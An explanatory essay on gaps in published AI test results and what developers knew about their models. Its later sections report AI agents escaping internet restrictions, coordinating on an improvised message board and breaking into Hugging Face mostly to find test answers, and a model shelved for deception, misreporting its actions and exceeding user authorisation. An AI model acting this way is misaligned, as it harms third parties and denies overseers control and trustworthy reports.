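California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the main example of a US state law in force. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to companies' safety policies. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and the largest developers must include a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion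 in damage. The report must list the languages the model supports, but developers don't have to publish test results in those languages. The report also doesn't have to cover bias, emissions or labour.

New York's RAISE Act also concerns severe harms from the most powerful models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bibliography of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists the act's full name, which includes the words "National Transparency" and "Independent Evaluation".

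Neither the EU's Act nor the California and New York laws prescribe a common list of tests that every developer must run and publish. Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid one, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and a fixed public list would tempt developers to train on the questions. A list written into a statute in 2022 might still require outdated tests such as BoolQ. But without a common list, two developers can both obey the law and have no published harm test in common.

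Regulators may come to know much more than the public, because results that a developer files with the AI Office do not add to the public record. Outside reviewers may also have to keep what they learn confidential. AI companies were calling for independent reviews, and Reuters reported in October 2026 on a dispute over how much of those reviews would become public.

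## Does a missing result mean the developer did not know?

A regulator or a confidential reviewer can know a result that the public record lacks, and so can the company that built the model. This matters for how to read the 17.9%. Someone who hears that the average model had published results on about three of HELM's 16 core scenarios may conclude that its developer had little idea how it would do on the other 13. That conclusion takes several steps:

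1. Nobody has published a result for the model on a certain test.
2. So the developer never ran the test.
3. So the developer could not tell what the model would score.
4. So the developer did not know how the model behaves on the kind of task that the test represents.

Even the starting point can be wrong, because people who count results sometimes miss one, as Liang and colleagues apparently did with YaLM.

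### From "not published" to "never run"

In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) ran into this problem when they tried to work out how far Indian language models trail the world's best. Agarwal is an official at an Indian government agency, and India's government pays for some of the models. The study uses only published scores, in eight areas such as coding, cybersecurity and Indian languages. A large share of the cells in its tables are marked "not reported".

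They give four possible meanings for those words. The developer may not have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, may have left it out for strategic reasons, or may have a model to which the test doesn't apply. They do not try to sort the cells into these groups, because the public record gives them no way to do it. Some of their empty cells are easier to interpret than others:

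| Empty cell | Probable reason |
|---|---|
| The leading models on MMLU | Strong models now score above 90, so developers have moved on to harder tests |
| Claude Opus 5 on three of the coding tests | Anthropic does not publish these scores, though the model leads a fourth coding test, SWE-bench Pro, with 79.2 |
| Varya, an Indian video model, on video understanding | The model generates video and does not answer questions about it |
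| Every Indian model on the four cybersecurity tests | Unknown |

Ten of the 12 organisations in the government's programme had no published scores in any of the eight areas. Agarwal and Jain say this reflects disclosure, not ability. Their index of how mature testing is in each area gives an area fewer points when Indian models have no published scores there. They acknowledge that this is somewhat circular and tell readers to treat the index as a measure of coverage.

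Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that the scores published with a modern release are only a small fraction of the evaluations that the developer ran. But much of the unpublished work repeats the same benchmarks on intermediate versions of a model, so developers did not necessarily run many other benchmarks. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that some results are withheld and some tests are never run. Some interviewees described reasons not to share results, while one company employee said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

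HELM's grid allows a rough calculation of how much this matters. It had 80 cells with a published result and 368 without. Suppose, for simplicity, that every published result came from the model's own developer and that developers published a fixed share of the tests they ran.

| Share of tests that developers published | Tests run | Run but not published | Never run | Share of the 368 empty cells that developers never ran |
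|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 348 | 95% |
| 50% | 160 | 80 | 288 | 78% |
| 20% | 400 | 320 | 48 | 13% |

If developers had run the tests for half of the empty cells, they would have kept about 70% of their results private. That seems unlikely for the datasets on HELM's core list, where a mediocre score would rarely have embarrassed a company. Developers therefore probably never ran the tests for most of the cells that were empty in 2022.

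This is only an average, though. Cohere's documentation had no test results, so the company kept any results it had private. It would be strange if a company had trained and sold four language models without testing them. Withholding is also more plausible for tests of bias or other harms, where a bad result can hurt the company.

### From "never run" to "could not have guessed"

A developer may skip a test because it expects to know the result. Outsiders can now roughly predict many missing scores from the published ones. They could not do this in 2022, but developers usually trained several sizes of a model and could try to extrapolate from the small ones to the largest.

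Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, which was itself building such models, examined how well this works in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They found that a model's average error in predicting text is very predictable, falling steadily as developers add parameters, training text and computation. Scores on many tasks tend to improve as this error falls. But performance on a specific task can stay near zero over a large range of model sizes and then jump.

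The first example Ganguli and colleagues give is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, the small versions of DeepMind's Gopher stayed below 30%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting such scores to forecasting the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

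Part of the jump in addition may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if any digit is wrong. If a model gets each of three digits right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. As p rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, p³ rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. A developer who looked at individual digits might have seen the ability coming, but only if they had chosen to test addition.

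Ganguli and colleagues chose their three examples because the improvements were abrupt, but scores on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper rose fairly smoothly with model size. For an ordinary reading test such as BoolQ, a developer with results for the smaller models could probably have guessed the largest model's score to within several points. So developers could sometimes estimate a score without running the test. Such estimates are least reliable when a new ability or kind of harm appears only in the largest model.

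### Abilities that people found after release

The best evidence that developers of this period did not fully know their models is what outsiders found in them. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google Research tested text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI was already selling. They used OpenAI's paid interface in April and May 2022.

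Kojima and colleagues changed very little about the usual test, in which the tester gives the model a question and asks for the answer straight away. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then sent back the question and the reasoning and asked for a final answer. They used the same sentence for every test and gave no solved examples.

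| Test | Accuracy when asked for the answer directly | Accuracy with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking whether a coin still shows heads | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

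The coin result exaggerates the gain. When the researchers worded the request for an answer differently, the model scored 53.8% without the added sentence, about what guessing would give, and 87.8% with it. The arithmetic results hardly changed with the different wording. The added sentence did not improve the model's answers to common-sense questions.

Before Kojima and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had gotten models to reason in writing by putting solved examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt. With eight such examples, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith, better than with Kojima and colleagues' single sentence. Kojima and colleagues found that the model could do much of this without examples, which Wei and colleagues had not checked.

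Someone at OpenAI may have tried the same thing. But a company that sells a model has a strong reason to announce that one sentence makes it about four times as accurate at arithmetic, so OpenAI's silence is much better evidence that it didn't know than silence about a bad result would be. Google also appears not to have known. The sentence raised the accuracy of Google's own model, PaLM, on MultiArith from 25.5% to 66.1%, and the researchers who found this included Google employees.

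In this case, a developer could have had a result and still not known what the model could do. A developer who ran MultiArith in the usual way would have recorded 17.7% and wrongly concluded that the model was poor at word problems. Including that result would have made the record look more complete but left everyone just as wrong about the model.

Users made discoveries too. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them a back door to the whole model. This was a failed restriction more than a hidden ability, but the game's makers had not foreseen it either.

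Ganguli and colleagues also showed how a developer can learn something about its own model by asking it an unusual question. They gave Anthropic's language models short descriptions of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked the models to predict whether each would commit another crime. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial tool that had scored the same defendants for that risk.

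When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted a new crime 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS made such mistakes more often for both groups. Ganguli and colleagues chose this task because they think nobody should use language models for it. Nobody had trained the models to judge defendants, and no standard benchmark collection would have prompted a developer to check. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a model's creators may not know most of what it can do, even after training it.

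"Most" is hard to support with a handful of examples, since nobody has a list of everything a model can do. The weaker claim, that developers were missing important things, is well supported. Anthropic also had little to gain commercially from admitting it, though the paper argues for more public money for outside research, which is some reason to stress the uncertainty.

### What developers had tested outside the grid

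A developer could know a good deal about its model without having a result on any of HELM's core scenarios. The same paper by Ganguli and colleagues gives examples from Anthropic. The company had measured how toxic its models' output was and found that toxicity rose steadily with model size. It had also red-teamed a chat assistant, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. When a tester asked it to say something offensive, the assistant listed offensive things that other AI systems had supposedly done, got some of the facts wrong, and gave misleading answers when asked whether it was sure. Red-teaming often produces a transcript and no score, and neither it nor the toxicity measurement could count as a result in HELM's grid.

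Anthropic was not alone in this. Reuel and colleagues gave their highest mark for reporting on bias to the one release they cover from spring 2020 and to both from the last quarter of 2021. These developers had tested for bias and described their tests in enough detail for others to understand them, but HELM's grid had no row for such tests.

The GPT-3 paper shows signs of a different kind of unpublished knowledge. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the word-meaning task WiC, so they must have had more results than the one in their table. Every developer that adjusts a prompt before reporting a score has worse scores that it did not publish, and users could have learned from them how easily the model's performance could change.

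All these examples come from papers that the developers chose to publish, which limits what anyone can show about 2022. Outsiders normally learn of a private test only when the company mentions it or an employee talks. Even when a company publishes results late, as OpenAI did with fairness results for GPT-3.5, outsiders can't tell from the date when its staff first had some idea of the answer. Two events in 2026 give a better view of what a company knew and when, because OpenAI disclosed both.

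### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet. They got around the restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were mostly looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

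| Date in 2026 | What people found out |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, made repairs and later resumed testing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, which had begun on about 11 July |
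| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity with the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The June alert appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's longer technical report. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI, whose models were responsible for the break-in, learned of it days after Hugging Face did.

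The agents were in the middle of a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI had run so often that it could identify the 198 of 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI therefore knew which tasks its models failed, but it had not measured what they would do after failing. A published ExploitGym score would not have filled that gap. There is a public score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack. The model that did most of it was for internal use only, so it did not appear in any public table.

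Somebody at OpenAI saw warning signs about eight weeks before the company made the connection, so this was not simply ignorance. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July investigation did not recognize the significance of these signs. The company later reviewed its own records of a training run that had contributed to the main model. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission as training went on, but it found this pattern only after using hindsight to improve its monitoring.

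"The developer knew" can therefore mean at least two things: that one employee saw something, or that the people who decide whether to stop a test or release a model understood it. With the models of 2022, too, a score on one researcher's computer would count as a test the developer ran, but it would have done little good if nobody responsible for selling the model had heard of it.

Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, but outsiders needed OpenAI's permission to examine its records of what the agents had done. At OpenAI's request, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at its offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to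 their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to 7 to 13 July. Either period leaves out late May, when the first team noticed something, and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. METR has since set out what a proper outside investigation would need to examine, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. It expects this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

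Other companies also checked their own records. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing. OpenAI had by then started looking for this kind of behaviour, and it detected a later case within minutes instead of weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access. Monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

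### The release that OpenAI shelved

The opposite situation came up in September. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided against it after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, gave an inaccurate account of what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

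The tests also found that the model had improved by giving up less easily on difficult tasks, and Jain told the newspaper that it is hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. So OpenAI had compared the model with the previous version on several qualities, which is more than most developers published for any model in 2022.

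The public got a description of the results but no scores. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out. Without names, numbers or methods, nobody outside OpenAI could compare the model with a competitor's or check whether OpenAI's standard was sensible. A description like this would get about a 1 on the 0-to-3 scale that Reuel and colleagues use for reporting on social harms.

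OpenAI's knowledge was also limited. At the end of September, it knew that the new model behaved worse but was still planning to investigate why. The public knows about this case only because the company talked to a newspaper. If a developer quietly drops a model after bad results, the public may never learn that the model existed. Tables of published scores mostly cover models that developers were willing to show, so they are a poor source on the failures that developers know about.

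### What customers and developers could each know

Four groups had an interest in how a model behaves, and their access to test results still differs a great deal:

| | Published results | Unpublished results | Own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Yes | No | Yes, on open models and on those they pay for |
| Outside researchers | Yes | Only what the developer shows them | The same, plus closed models if the developer agrees |
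| Regulators | Yes | In the EU, they can now demand the developer's documentation | In the EU, the Commission can now evaluate models itself |
| Developers | Yes | Their own | Yes, at any time, including before release |

The 17.9% figure counts only published results. In 2022, customers and researchers could look up few test results beyond these. The figure even overstates what they could use, because some of the results it counts were scores from fine-tuned models that they couldn't compare with anything else. They could fill some gaps by testing models themselves, but most customers lacked the money and skill.

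Developers could have known the scores on at least 17.9% of the core scenarios on average, since they could read all the published results for their models and add private ones. If they had privately run half of the 368 missing tests, they would have had results for 59% of the grid, and the published count does not rule this out. More results would not guarantee that they understood their models, as the arithmetic results in 2022 and the attack in 2026 both showed.

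A developer's private results made no difference to customers. Someone choosing between J1-Grande and Cohere xlarge in the autumn of 2022 could not look up a test score for either model, even if AI21 Labs and Cohere had unpublished results.
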